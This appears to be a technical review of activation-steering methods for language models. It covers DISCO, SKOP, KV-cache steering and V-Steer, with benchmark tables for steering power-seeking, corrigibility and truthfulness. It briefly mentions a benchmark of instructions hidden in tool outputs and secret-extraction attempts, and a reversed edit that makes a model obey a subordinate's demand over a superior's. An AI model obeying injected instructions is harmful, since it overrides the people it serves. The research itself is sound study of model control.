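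The ratio formula for queries still holds under RoPE, with rotated vectors in place of the originals. If r is added before the rotation, its effect on a key's attention weight also depends on the key's distance from the query.

Torop and colleagues steered two models, both of which use RoPE. They did not test key steering because their proposition made the test seem unnecessary, so their results don't show whether adding a key vector before the rotation would be useless in practice.

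### Concepts are easy to separate in queries, keys and values

A mean-difference vector makes most sense where examples with and without a behaviour form two distinct clusters. Torop and colleagues tested for such clusters with a simple classifier. They recorded a vector at the last token of each example, averaged the vectors within each class, and assigned each new example to the class with the nearer average. They ran the test on every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with four datasets. Three cover a model's inclination towards power, wealth and corrigibility, which here means accepting changes that would make it less helpful, honest or harmless. The fourth, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite answers based on a common myth or misconception.

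In all eight model-dataset pairs, the classifier reached high accuracy in a larger share of query and value spaces than of head outputs. One likely reason is that a head's output averages values from many tokens, while the last token's query and value come directly from its own residual stream.

The same was true of the key spaces. If adding the same vector to every key really has no effect, then accurate separation isn't enough to make a space steerable. Accurate separation shows that the space contains the information, but whether an added vector changes the output depends on how the rest of the model uses that space.

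### Steering results for DISCO

Torop and colleagues compared DISCO with seven methods that add the same kind of vector elsewhere. For example, CAA adds it to a layer's output, and Communication Steering adds it to the normalised input of attention. GPT-4o rated the steered answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed power-seeking, wealth-seeking or corrigibility. In one TruthfulQA test, the models chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. In the other, they answered open questions, and their answers had to be both true and informative. Each cell gives the Llama result first and the Gemma result second.

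| Method | Power-seeking | Corrigibility | Wealth-seeking | TruthfulQA, two options (%) | TruthfulQA, open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 / 1.62 | 1.94 / 1.56 | 1.71 / 1.56 | 72.0 / 83.5 | 46.1 / 67.5 |
| CAA | 2.49 / 2.57 | 2.78 / 2.45 | 2.11 / 2.09 | 81.5 / 84.0 | 77.0 / 79.4 |
| Communication Steering | 2.91 / 2.61 | 2.99 / 3.03 | 2.25 / 1.94 | 82.7 / 86.0 | 82.3 / 90.5 |
| DISCO-Q | 2.54 / 1.73 | 3.29 / 2.66 | 2.05 / 1.66 | 84.4 / 86.8 | 65.8 / 75.7 |
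| DISCO-V | 2.98 / 2.57 | 2.93 / 3.17 | 2.43 / 2.25 | 79.0 / 86.0 | 83.1 / 82.7 |
| DISCO-QV | 3.11 / 2.70 | 3.49 / 3.61 | 2.47 / 2.13 | 84.4 / 87.7 | 80.7 / 86.4 |

Six further tests aimed to suppress a behaviour. Across all 16 experiments, a DISCO variant came first in 13. This count slightly favours DISCO, because it has three entries and each rival has one, but DISCO-QV alone beat all seven rivals in 12 of the 16. The three experiments that DISCO lost were all on Gemma.

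Some of DISCO's leads are large. On corrigibility, DISCO-QV beats Communication Steering by 19.1% on Gemma, and its lead of 0.50 on Llama is more than five standard errors. But on TruthfulQA, with 243 test questions, DISCO leads the best rival by two to four questions, which could easily be chance.

On the open TruthfulQA questions, a model can avoid saying anything false by saying that it doesn't know. Unsteered Llama gave true answers to 80.7% of the questions but informative ones to only 65.0%. DISCO-V raised these figures to 85.2% and 96.7%. Most of the jump from 46.1% to 83.1% therefore comes from evading fewer questions, and only a little from giving fewer false answers.

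DISCO-Q does well when the model chooses between two answers and poorly when it has to write its own. Torop and colleagues suggest this is because a two-option prompt contains the correct answer, so shifting attention can help the model pick it. An open question doesn't contain the answer, and the ratio formula shows that query steering can't supply it.

Communication Steering, the strongest competing method, is a special case of DISCO-QV. Because W_Q and W_V are linear, the mean difference between queries is W_Q times the mean difference between inputs, and likewise for values. Adding the input mean difference with strength α is therefore the same as adding the query and value mean differences, both with strength α. Changing the input also shifts every key, so the equivalence is exact only if that shift cancels. In models with RoPE it doesn't fully cancel, so the two methods are only approximately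 equivalent.

Torop and colleagues looked for the largest steering strength at which no more than 3% of validation answers became ungrammatical or incoherent. This limit was three to eight times as high for queries as for values. Communication Steering uses one strength for both, and its limit was close to the one for values, so its query part is much weaker than it could be. DISCO-QV sets the two strengths separately, and on corrigibility, which Torop and colleagues examined in detail, it did better with a much stronger query vector.

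However, the 3% limit applies only to the wording of answers to questions about the steered behaviour, so a model could meet it and still fail to use a number given in a maths problem.

### Attention drawn away from the tokens that matter

A vector added to the residual stream also reaches the queries. After normalisation, W_Q turns it into a query vector r, and the ratio formula applies. The methods people use to choose steering vectors don't prevent r from favouring the keys of irrelevant tokens. In the three-token example, adding (−1, 1) to the query cut the first two tokens' combined share of attention from 98% to 76%.

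*Don't Lose Focus* calls this attention rerouting and measures it for vectors added directly to queries. Steering the residual stream also changes the keys, the values and the feed-forward network, which makes the effect harder to isolate, so the paper leaves that case for later work.

For each head, the focus set is the smallest group of tokens that together receive 80% of the unsteered model's attention, and the other tokens form the tail. Prompts averaged about 250 tokens, and the focus set had fewer than 30. Adding a power-seeking vector at a strength of 4 to Llama 3.1 8B's queries during ordinary tasks reduced the focus set's share of attention by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases and by at least 25 points in 10%. Each case is one head at one step of generation.

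A focus token may not be informative. Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and taking attention from that token may do little harm. The effect on the model's answers is more convincing evidence. The next table shows Llama's results on two steering tasks and four ordinary tests: IFBench (following precise instructions), ARC (school science), HellaSwag (common sense) and GSM8K. Scores on the ordinary tests are averages over four steering vectors.

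| Method | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA, open | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| CAA | 2.49 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Communication Steering | 2.91 | 81.6 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 35.5 | 10.2 |
| DISCO-Q | 2.55 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Angular Steering | 2.13 | 56.9 | 19.5 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
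| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

DISCO-Q lowers the model's GSM8K score by more than two thirds, and Communication Steering lowers it even more. The steering scores are close to those that Torop and colleagues reported for the same methods, so the steering strengths were probably similar, and the earlier check for coherent wording evidently did not detect most of this damage.

Each strength was chosen only to maximise steering, so the losses are close to a worst case. Not all of the losses reflect worse reasoning. Guessing on ARC would score about 25%, so a score of 15.8% suggests that many replies contained no usable answer.

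The GSM8K answers illustrate how a model can lose attention. In one problem, Ashley's pizza delivery costs $15, and the model has to calculate how much she should pay if she tips a fifth of that. With DISCO-Q and the power-seeking vector, the model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the price of the pizza was missing. In another problem, it correctly halved a car's speed of 60 miles per hour and then said it didn't know the speed.

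At a strength of 5, the steered model made such false claims of missing information in 11 of 100 answers, compared with none for the unsteered model. Accuracy fell from 75% to 53%, so these claims explain at most half of the drop. The rest may come from less obvious failures of attention or from another effect of the vector.

### Projecting out the harmful directions

*Don't Lose Focus* proposes SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), which removes the part of the vector r added to the queries that moves attention from the focus set to the tail. The ratio formula shows that r changes the gap between the scores of a focus token a and a tail token b by α r · (kₐ − k_b) / √d, so only the component of r along kₐ − k_b shifts attention between them.

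SKOP runs the unsteered model on 4,000 prompts from four ordinary datasets and collects these key differences for each head. It averages their outer products into a matrix Σ = mean[(kₐ − k_b)(kₐ − k_b)ᵀ]. The average squared change in the gap is then α² rᵀΣr / d. The leading eigenvectors of Σ are the directions in which a query vector disturbs the gap most. SKOP takes as many of them as it needs to cover 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, places them in the columns of a matrix U, and replaces r with

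r̃ = r − UUᵀr.

SKOP does this only in the 20% of heads with the largest rᵀΣr / ‖r‖², which measures how strongly the vector disturbs the gap relative to its length. The other heads keep the original vector. Calibration takes less than five minutes on one GPU. During generation, SKOP adds only one matrix-vector multiplication per selected head.

In the three-token example, the first two tokens form the focus set and the third is the tail. The key differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so Σ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and its top direction, the first coordinate, covers exactly 90% of the total. Removing that direction turns the steering vector (−1, 1) into (0, 1). The steered query becomes (1, 1), with scores of 4, 2 and 0 and attention weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The focus tokens keep 98% of the attention. The edit still has a large effect, but it moves attention from the second focus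 token to the first.

On Llama, SKOP keeps nearly all of DISCO-Q's steering effect and recovers most of the performance that DISCO-Q loses on ordinary tests. The average over the four tests is 59.6% without steering, 26.6% with DISCO-Q and 55.5% with SKOP. The model falsely claims that information is missing 1 time in 100, down from 11. In the pizza problem, the steered model correctly answers $18 and then adds that careful handling of money is a step towards influence and wealth.

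However, SKOP can't steer better than the query vector it starts from. Communication Steering still scores 16 points higher on open TruthfulQA questions, because it also adds content through the values. Angular Steering, which rotates activations towards a target direction, averages 49.7% on the ordinary tests but steers less.

On Gemma, SKOP loses more of the steering effect. Unsteered Gemma scores 1.62 for power-seeking. The unprojected query vector raises this to 2.61 but cuts the average on ordinary tests from 57.0% to 12.6%. SKOP removes 44 directions per selected head, which brings the average back to 50.0%. The power-seeking score is then 2.25, so 64% of the original increase remains.

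SKOP might work only because it shortens the vector. *Don't Lose Focus* tests this on Llama with a truthfulness vector at a fixed strength of 4. The last column is the average of the HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

| Vector in the selected 20% of heads | Vector in the other heads | TruthfulQA, open | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Full | Full | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| None | Full | 58.2 | 56.6 |
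| Shortened to SKOP's length | Full | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| Projected (SKOP) | Full | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| Full | None | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Projected | None | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| Removed part only | None | 47.8 | 54.5 |

Shortening the vector without changing its direction recovers only 7 of the 43.6 points lost on ordinary tests, whereas the projection recovers 33. When only the selected heads are steered, the part of the vector that SKOP keeps adds 7.4 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 8.4 for the full vector. The part it removes adds 1.7 points and causes most of the damage. These results are good evidence that the vector's direction matters. But steering only the unselected heads adds 12.1 points of truthfulness, compared with 19.5 for steering every head, so much of the effect that SKOP preserves comes from heads it doesn't alter.

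The calibration prompts include GSM8K, which is also one of the tests, but this overlap doesn't explain the result. With instruction-following prompts alone, the average over the four tests is 52.4%, compared with 55.5% for the full mixture. The weakest calibration set, reading-comprehension prompts alone, still gives 42.7%.

### Why steering needs some rerouting

A query vector affects its own layer only by moving attention, so removing all rerouting would also remove its effect there. By the ratio formula, a query vector r leaves attention unchanged only if r · kⱼ is the same for every token. In the three-token example, the keys differ along both entries, and only the zero vector leaves every weight unchanged for every query.

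In a real head, the keys vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, so a projection can remove the main directions and leave the rest. *Don't Lose Focus* removed increasing numbers of them. Removing directions that account for only 20% of the variation in the keys was enough to eliminate most of the truthfulness effect, while performance on ordinary tests recovered. The steering apparently works through the directions along which the keys vary most.

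SKOP avoids this by protecting only the balance between the focus set and the tail. *Don't Lose Focus* suggests that the remaining effect comes mainly from moving attention among the focus tokens, as in the example. This is plausible because these tokens hold 80% of the attention, but nobody has yet tested it separately from shifts within the tail or the remaining movement between the two sets. SKOP also benefits from leaving 80% of the heads untouched, so comparing it with the broader projection doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of directions.

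Long texts are a natural test because the model has to find a few important tokens among thousands of others. In one experiment, Llama had to retrieve a fact hidden in a text of up to 16,000 tokens while a steering vector made it put quotation marks around its answer.

| Method | Retrieval at 1,000 tokens | Retrieval at 16,000 | Quotation marks at 1,000 | Quotation marks at 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
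| Unsteered | 100.0 | 97.8 | – | – |
| DISCO-Q | 99.5 | 72.6 | 88.5 | 36.4 |
| Communication Steering | 98.3 | 55.7 | 89.6 | 65.8 |
| SKOP | 99.8 | 88.2 | 84.6 | 71.6 |

DISCO-Q loses most of its steering effect at 16,000 tokens, but Communication Steering loses much less. This fits the formulas, in which a query vector works only through the tokens in the context, while a value vector reaches the output in full however long the text is. The experiment used one model and a simple formatting task, so the result may not carry over to behaviours such as honesty.

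### Following a value vector into the residual stream

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, follow value steering one step further, from the head's output to the residual stream. If a vector s reaches the value input of one head at every token, each value changes by W_V s. The weights sum to one, so the head's output changes by W_V s as well, and the output matrix W_O turns this into a fixed addition to the residual stream:

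new attention output = old attention output + W_O W_V s.

The added term is linear in s and doesn't depend on the attention pattern. The derivation ignores the normalisation before attention, which in a real model rescales s by an amount that varies by token.

In one of their experiments, the rerouting hardly mattered. They used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a single vector for the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised the model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 36.9%. They then added the vector to individual parts of the final layer instead. Adding it after attention, so that it skipped the queries, keys and values, preserved more than half of the gain. Adding it to the value input of one particular head recovered the rest, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys had little effect.

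The result was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where no single head accounted for the part of the gain that went through attention. Because the experiment injected the vector into one head at a time, it could also have missed a query effect spread over many heads. In both models, however, a vector trained directly for the position after attention worked about as well as the original. A residual-stream vector always shifts the queries, but in these final layers the gain evidently didn't depend on that shift.

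### The link to low-rank fine-tuning

*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant it adds to every result. DISCO-V therefore amounts to giving W_V a new bias, and DISCO-Q does the same for W_Q.

In the simplest case of LoRA fine-tuning, the change to the weights has rank one, so W becomes W + baᵀ and the output for an input x changes by b(a · x). *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering, in which b is the steering vector and a · x sets how strongly it applies to each input.

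Whether such an update behaves like a steering vector in the residual stream depends on which matrix it changes. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proves this for linear attention, a simplified version without the softmax in which a head's output is

oᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ.

A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. A rank-one update to one of the three matrices changes the output by

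- b Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ)(a · xⱼ) for the value matrix,
- (a · xᵢ) Σⱼ (b · kⱼ) vⱼ for the query matrix,
- (qᵢ · b) Σⱼ (a · xⱼ) vⱼ for the key matrix.

Updating the value matrix changes the attention output only along b, and the size and sign of the change depend on the text. The output matrix then maps b to one fixed direction in the residual stream. Updating the output matrix also changes the residual stream along a single direction. An update to the query or key matrix adds a mixture of the values in the context, so the direction of the change varies with the text. The results for the value and output matrices also hold for ordinary softmax attention within one layer, because neither matrix affects that layer's attention weights.

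The key update has an effect because a · xⱼ differs between tokens, so each key moves by a different amount. Adding the same vector to every key would have no effect, because it cancels in the softmax.

The experiments in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* agree with the proof. Updates to value and output matrices produced shifts along exactly one direction. Query and key updates spread over more directions and needed larger weight changes to alter behaviour by a similar amount. Torop and colleagues likewise found that queries tolerate much larger steering vectors than values do. Both results suggest that behaviour is less sensitive to changes in queries than to changes of the same size in values, although the first experiment changed weights and the second changed activations.

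This matters when replacing a fine-tuned model with a steered one. *First-Order Steering* (2026) computes steering vectors from LoRA adapters. It estimates how an adapter shifts a layer's output on many inputs, then averages those shifts, which gives the fixed vector closest to all of them. The average can preserve a value adapter's direction exactly, but a query or key adapter's shifts may point in different directions on different texts and partly cancel, so one vector could lose much of what the adapter learned.

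Other work connects steering and weight updates more generally. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives conditions under which steering can reproduce small weight updates, and concludes that the output of a whole block is an especially expressive place to steer, which favours the residual stream over queries and values. Conversely, *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) proves that LoRA-style updates to later query, key or value matrices can reproduce additive steering if the network is close to linear around the relevant activations. For queries, the ratio formula limits the range over which this assumption holds, because attention ratios change exponentially with the strength of the vector.

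*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* also found that when every attention matrix was trainable, the query and key changes interacted with the value and output changes, so their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. DISCO-QV's two vectors can't interact within a single head, because the value vector adds αu to the output regardless of the attention weights. Any interaction must arise in later layers.

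## Editing stored keys and values once, after the prompt

DISCO adds its vectors to every token, including each new one the model writes. Other methods edit the stored keys or values once, after the model has read the prompt. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) used such an edit to make small models reason step by step before they answer.

### Cache steering: one token in every layer

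To find the vectors, Belitsky and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same 5 to 12 solved questions, followed by the same new question. In one prompt the solutions include reasoning written by GPT-4o, and in the other they give only the answers. Belitsky and colleagues recorded the key and value of each prompt's last token in every layer, and averaged the differences over 100 to 400 pairs. Each layer gets its own key vector s_K and value vector s_V. For a new question without solved examples, the method changes the cached entries of one token to

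k′ = k + c_K s_K and v′ = v + c_V s_V.

The edit worked best at the kind of token the vectors came from, typically the line break after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. But the model predicts the first word of its answer from the output of the prompt's last token, which it computes while reading the prompt. An edit made afterwards can't change that word, which may already commit the model to a bare answer. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral extra token, such as another line break. They edit the cached keys and values of the original last token, and the model then predicts its first word from the extra token, which attends to the edited entries.

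With c_V = 1, the edited token has roughly the value it would have had after worked examples. The chosen strengths were 1 to 3 for GSM8K and 4 to 10 for the other benchmarks. They probably need to be so high because later tokens give the edited token only part of their attention. If a later token gives it a share a of its attention, then by the attention formula, the head's output shifts by a c_V s_V. With 5% of the attention and a strength of 6, that is only 0.3 s_V. DISCO adds its value vector to every token's value, so the vector reaches the output in full.

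### Whether the edit compounds

A vector added to the residual stream in layer 10 affects everything later layers compute from that stream, and a hook adds the vector again at every step. Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering avoids this build-up. Later layers don't use layer 10's stored value to compute their own, so one can edit every layer without the edits altering each other.

That is true of the stored entries, but not of the tokens that attend to them. When a new token attends to the edited one in layer 1, the new token's residual stream shifts, which changes its query, key and value in layer 2. Attention in layer 2 then adds another edited value, and by the last layer the token has accumulated a shift from every layer. Its own keys and values pass some of this on to later tokens. The edit spreads less than a vector added afresh to every token, but a strong edit can still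 disrupt the text.

This happened in one of their own tests. They made vectors from five styles of reasoning and used each on 20 questions with SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. The answers followed the intended style 95% of the time for numbered steps, but only 35% for a format that starts with a strategy and then carries it out. In that format, half the answers repeated "Strategy:" in a loop, probably because the steering was too strong.

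On ARC, Llama 3.2 1B scored 53.7% without steering. Steering raised the score to 55.0% at the best value strength, 6, but lowered it to less than 52% at strengths above 8. Using three solved examples per prompt instead of one lowered the score from 55.8% to 52.4%. Changing these settings didn't make the method fail catastrophically, but it affected the score more than steering did. Belitsky and colleagues nonetheless call the method robust to such settings.

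### Longer answers and small gains

The main tests cover six models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters. Besides ARC and GSM8K, they use CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and PIQA, which has questions about everyday physical tasks. The table gives the average change from the unsteered score, in percentage points. The prompt is the phrase "Let's think step by step", and activation steering uses CAA in a single layer.

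| Benchmark | Prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering | Cache steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| PIQA | +2.3 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +3.2 |

When the model always picks its most probable token, cache steering helps in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest of these gains is on ARC with Llama 3.2 3B, from 74.32% to 79.27%, or 58 more correct answers out of 1,172. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B drops from 76.34% to 75.81%, a loss of seven questions that could easily be chance. When the model samples its answers instead, as chatbots usually do, cache steering helps in only 14 of the 24 combinations.

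The method gains an average of 1.3 points across all four benchmarks, compared with 1.4 for the prompt. It works about as well as the prompt and better than the activation steering it was compared with. Each token takes about 10 milliseconds with or without the method, compared with about 15 for activation steering.

Answer lengths help explain the pattern. On ARC, Llama 3.2 3B's average answer grows from 190 to 301 tokens. On GSM8K it grows only from 171 to 179, probably because the models already write out their calculations there and have little to gain. Longer reasoning doesn't always help. On CommonsenseQA, Phi-4-mini's answers become seven times as long, at 443 tokens, but its accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered that the windscreen wiper made driving in bad weather safer. With steering, it reasoned at length about the time drivers lost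 by stopping and starting the car, and chose the wrong option.

In a later test, the edit raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 7.4 points on a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, while the prompt lowered it by 3.5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the edit and the prompt each raised the score by 4.6 points. That gain is nine more correct answers out of 198, so it isn't strong evidence that the method improves with scale.

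These gains provide almost no evidence about editing keys, because Belitsky and colleagues set c_K to zero and edited only values in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception was Qwen2-0.5B on CommonsenseQA, where c_K was 0.2 and accuracy fell from 47.4% to 46.0%.

### Knowledge Packs: values bend, then break

In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), Pustovit first used the cache for a different purpose, to supply facts. A model reads the facts in advance, then reloads its stored keys and values when a question arrives. Because of the causal mask, the answers should be the same as if the facts were in the prompt. They were identical in all 700 comparisons on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

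Pustovit then tried to steer the models by editing such a cache. The examples were 30 pairs of short programs, one careful about errors and one careless, with the same structure and variable names. The difference between the two sets of cached values, multiplied by a strength α, goes into a fresh cache:

V′ = V + α(V_good − V_bad).

The formula adds whole caches, so the edit appears to reach every stored position. It leaves the keys unchanged. The models then wrote programs for 15 tasks, and a script counted defensive patterns such as error handling, up to nine per program. Pustovit calls an output coherent if its syntax is valid.

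| Strength α | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | Text in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: patterns | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 1.93 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3-8B: coherent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 27% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B: patterns | 1.47 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 27% | – |

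At the best steering strength for each model, the steered models score 53% and 65% as high as the same models with text in the prompt. These figures slightly overstate the effect of steering, because the unsteered models already write some of these patterns. Steering achieves 43% of the prompt's improvement over the unsteered score on both models. Nearly all of steering's improvement comes from the middle layers.

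The collapse is abrupt, especially in Qwen. The attention formula alone doesn't predict this, because with fixed attention weights, doubling α only doubles the shift in a head's output. Normalisation in the next layer probably contributes. If a shift is perpendicular to the original residual stream and three times as long, normalising the sum shrinks the original part to 32% of its former length. Errors can then compound, because each new token depends on the model's earlier output, and one misplaced bracket is enough to make a program invalid.

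With only 15 tasks, the exact scores are uncertain. In another experiment with the same strength of 2.0, a vector for defensive code gave Qwen a score of 1.27 instead of 1.93. That experiment also tested a vector for well-documented code. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.0003 on Qwen and 0.040 on Llama, and Pustovit took this to be why they could be combined without interference. But random vectors in a space this large are also nearly perpendicular. On Llama, the defensive vector raised the documentation score more than the documentation vector did (3.80 against 3.53), and the documentation vector scored slightly higher on defensive patterns (1.93 against 1.87). Both vectors seem to encourage more careful code in general rather than control documentation and defensiveness separately.

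### Steering a cache that also holds facts

Valid syntax is a weak test of whether a model still works properly. Pustovit also gave Qwen3-8B cached passages containing the answers to 200 HotpotQA questions and, in the middle layers, added a value vector for a formal, detailed style.

| Strength α | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.5% | 73.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 40.5% |
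| Formality score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Words per answer | 35 | 45 | 49 | 53 | 55 |

At a strength of 2.0, which worked best for Qwen's programs, the model loses almost half of its correct answers. This loss is worse than it looks because the scoring accepts any response that contains the right answer, which should favor longer responses.

Steering at strengths up to 0.7 causes no measurable loss of accuracy, but it also changes the style only slightly. Putting both the facts and a request for formality in the prompt gave better results than steering at 0.7, with 77.5% for accuracy and 0.26 for formality. This comparison is only approximate, because the prompts probably differed in some other way. Without steering, answers averaged 35 words with cached facts and 11 with the facts as text, even though the two should give identical outputs.

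### Why key edits failed in one experiment and not the other

Pustovit first tried adding differences to keys as well as values. At a strength of 1.0, only 27% of outputs were coherent, which is consistent with 4 of the 15 tasks. Editing only the values at that strength left every program valid, so the key edits probably caused the incoherence. Belitsky and colleagues, however, reported that varying the key strength between 0 and 0.4 made little difference to Llama 3.2 1B's score on ARC, which was highest, at 56.4%, with a strength of 0.3.

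Pustovit blames RoPE, on the grounds that adding keys rotated for different positions produces garbage. But rotation by itself doesn't prevent addition. If all three keys come from position i, then

R(i)k + α(R(i)k_good − R(i)k_bad) = R(i)[k + α(k_good − k_bad)],

which is the same as making the edit first and rotating afterwards. RoPE causes trouble only when the positions differ, and a small difference matters mainly for the fast-turning entries.

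On this account, cache steering should have had the bigger problem, because it takes its vectors from the end of long prompts with several solved examples and adds them near the end of a short prompt. The prompts with reasoning are also longer than those without, so even the two keys in each difference have different rotations. If the cache stored rotated keys, as it usually does, s_K was badly misaligned, yet it did no visible harm. Averaging may have helped, because over hundreds of prompts of different lengths, the fast-rotating entries point in all directions and largely cancel, leaving a smaller vector made up mostly of the slow-rotating ones.

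Another result in *Knowledge Packs* counts against a simple RoPE explanation. When Pustovit joined two separately computed caches without correcting their positions, so that both started at position zero, accuracy fell only from 84% to 78%. The model therefore tolerated many wrongly rotated keys fairly well. But those keys were otherwise intact, and their relative positions within each cache were correct, so this is a milder disturbance than adding a misaligned vector to every key.

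The number of edited positions is a more convincing explanation. Suppose a query scores 5 against the one relevant token and 0 against 100 others, which gives the relevant token 60% of the attention. If a bad edit raises the score of one other token by 2, that share falls only to 58%. If bad edits instead raise half of the other scores by 2 and lower all the remaining scores by 2, including the relevant token's, its share falls to 5%. A single edited key does serious damage only if its score becomes very high, but editing every key can leave the model with little attention on the relevant parts of the prompt.

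The tokens being compared may also be mismatched. Careful programs contain extra lines for handling errors, so unless Pustovit aligned the texts, the tokens at a given position soon stop corresponding. The difference between the key of a bracket and the key of a variable name, for example, would then have little to do with care. SEKA and PRISM-Δ avoid this problem by amplifying part of each token's own key, and they edit many keys at once in models with RoPE without such a collapse.

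The two experiments also used different strengths, 1.0 and at most 0.4, so they don't establish a single cause. It is also unclear whether their results conflict much. The best key strength in cache steering added about 1.4 points, or 16 questions, for one model on one benchmark, which could be due to chance. Belitsky and colleagues didn't use that strength in their main results, even for that model. Their experiment shows that a weak edit to one key is harmless, but doesn't show that it is useful. One could separate the explanations by editing only the keys at a fixed strength, at one token or at all of them, with and without first undoing the rotation.

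### V-Steer: rescaling whole values

V-Steer, from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (July 2026), rescales stored values to help models follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicts with it. For example, a company's system prompt might tell a model to answer in English while the user asks for French. The model should follow the system prompt, but models often follow the user. V-Steer multiplies the stored values of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25. It doesn't change the keys or add a vector.

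Within a head, this has the same effect as multiplying the attention weights without rescaling them to sum to 100%. If a query's attention is 10% on the system's instruction, 40% on the user's and 50% on the remaining text, the effective weights become 35%, 10% and 50%. PASTA rescales its weights, so boosting one passage reduces the share of all the others. V-Steer leaves the weights on the remaining text unchanged, but the total can exceed 100%. If the system's instruction already had 60% and the user's had none, the effective weights would add up to 250%, which may be one reason why strong boosts make the generated text incoherent.

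V-Steer chooses its heads by direct logit attribution, which splits the score of a possible next token into contributions from different parts of the model. The score for token y is the dot product of the last residual stream with a vector r_y. Because the residual stream is a running total, one head's reading of an earlier token t directly contributes (leaving out normalisation)

c_t = a_t (r_y · W_O v_t),

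where a_t is the attention weight and W_O the head's output matrix. V-Steer takes y to be the model's most probable first token and adds up these contributions over each instruction. It edits the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's.

Suppose the most probable first token is the French "Je". In one head, the user's instruction contributes 1.2 to the token's score and the system's instruction contributes −0.2. After the edit, the contributions are 0.3 and −0.7, so their sum falls from 1.0 to −0.4 and "Je" becomes less likely. The calculation needs only one pass over the prompt. But several query heads usually share a set of stored values, so V-Steer must edit the shared values if any of those heads meets the condition. With four query heads per group, if a quarter of all query heads met the condition at random, the edit would reach 68% of the groups.

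### Results and costs of V-Steer

Control Illusion is a benchmark of directly conflicting instructions, such as one to write at least ten sentences and another to write fewer than five. The table shows how often models followed the system message's instruction in the benchmark's simpler version, with the task included in both the system and user messages. The emphasised prompt adds a sentence telling the model it must always follow the constraint. In the last column, the edit covers both messages in full instead of just the conflicting phrases.

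| Model | Unsteered | Emphasised prompt | V-Steer | V-Steer on whole messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

These effects are much larger than those of the other two cache edits, and here steering clearly works better than asking the model. Editing attention weights, in the same heads or in all of them, scored 58% to 79% across the benchmark's settings, below V-Steer in each one. It also made generation take 2.4 times as long, while V-Steer added about 1%. The last column, for steering whole messages, matters in practice because message boundaries are always known, whereas someone has to find the conflicting phrases. But steering whole messages sometimes works less well. With longer instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.2% with exact phrases and 49.0% with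 whole messages.

V-Steer applies whatever marks it is given. When a user's message attributed one demand to a CEO and another to an intern, the reversed edit lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed the CEO's demand from 42.1% to 14.9%.

The choice of heads also matters, although steering every head works about as well as steering the selected ones. On one Control Illusion setting with Llama 3.1 8B, steering the selected heads gave 83.5% and steering every head gave 83.9%. Steering a random half gave 58.6%, and steering the heads that V-Steer rejects gave 5.4%, slightly less than no steering. Steering the selected heads produced repetitive text in 0.02% of outputs, compared with 0.29% for all heads. Direct attribution does not account for how later layers use a head's output, but a gradient-based measure that does was no better.

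IHEval is a broader benchmark that also covers instructions hidden in tool outputs and attempts to extract secrets. HieraCRO, in the last column, trains the model to respect the hierarchy.

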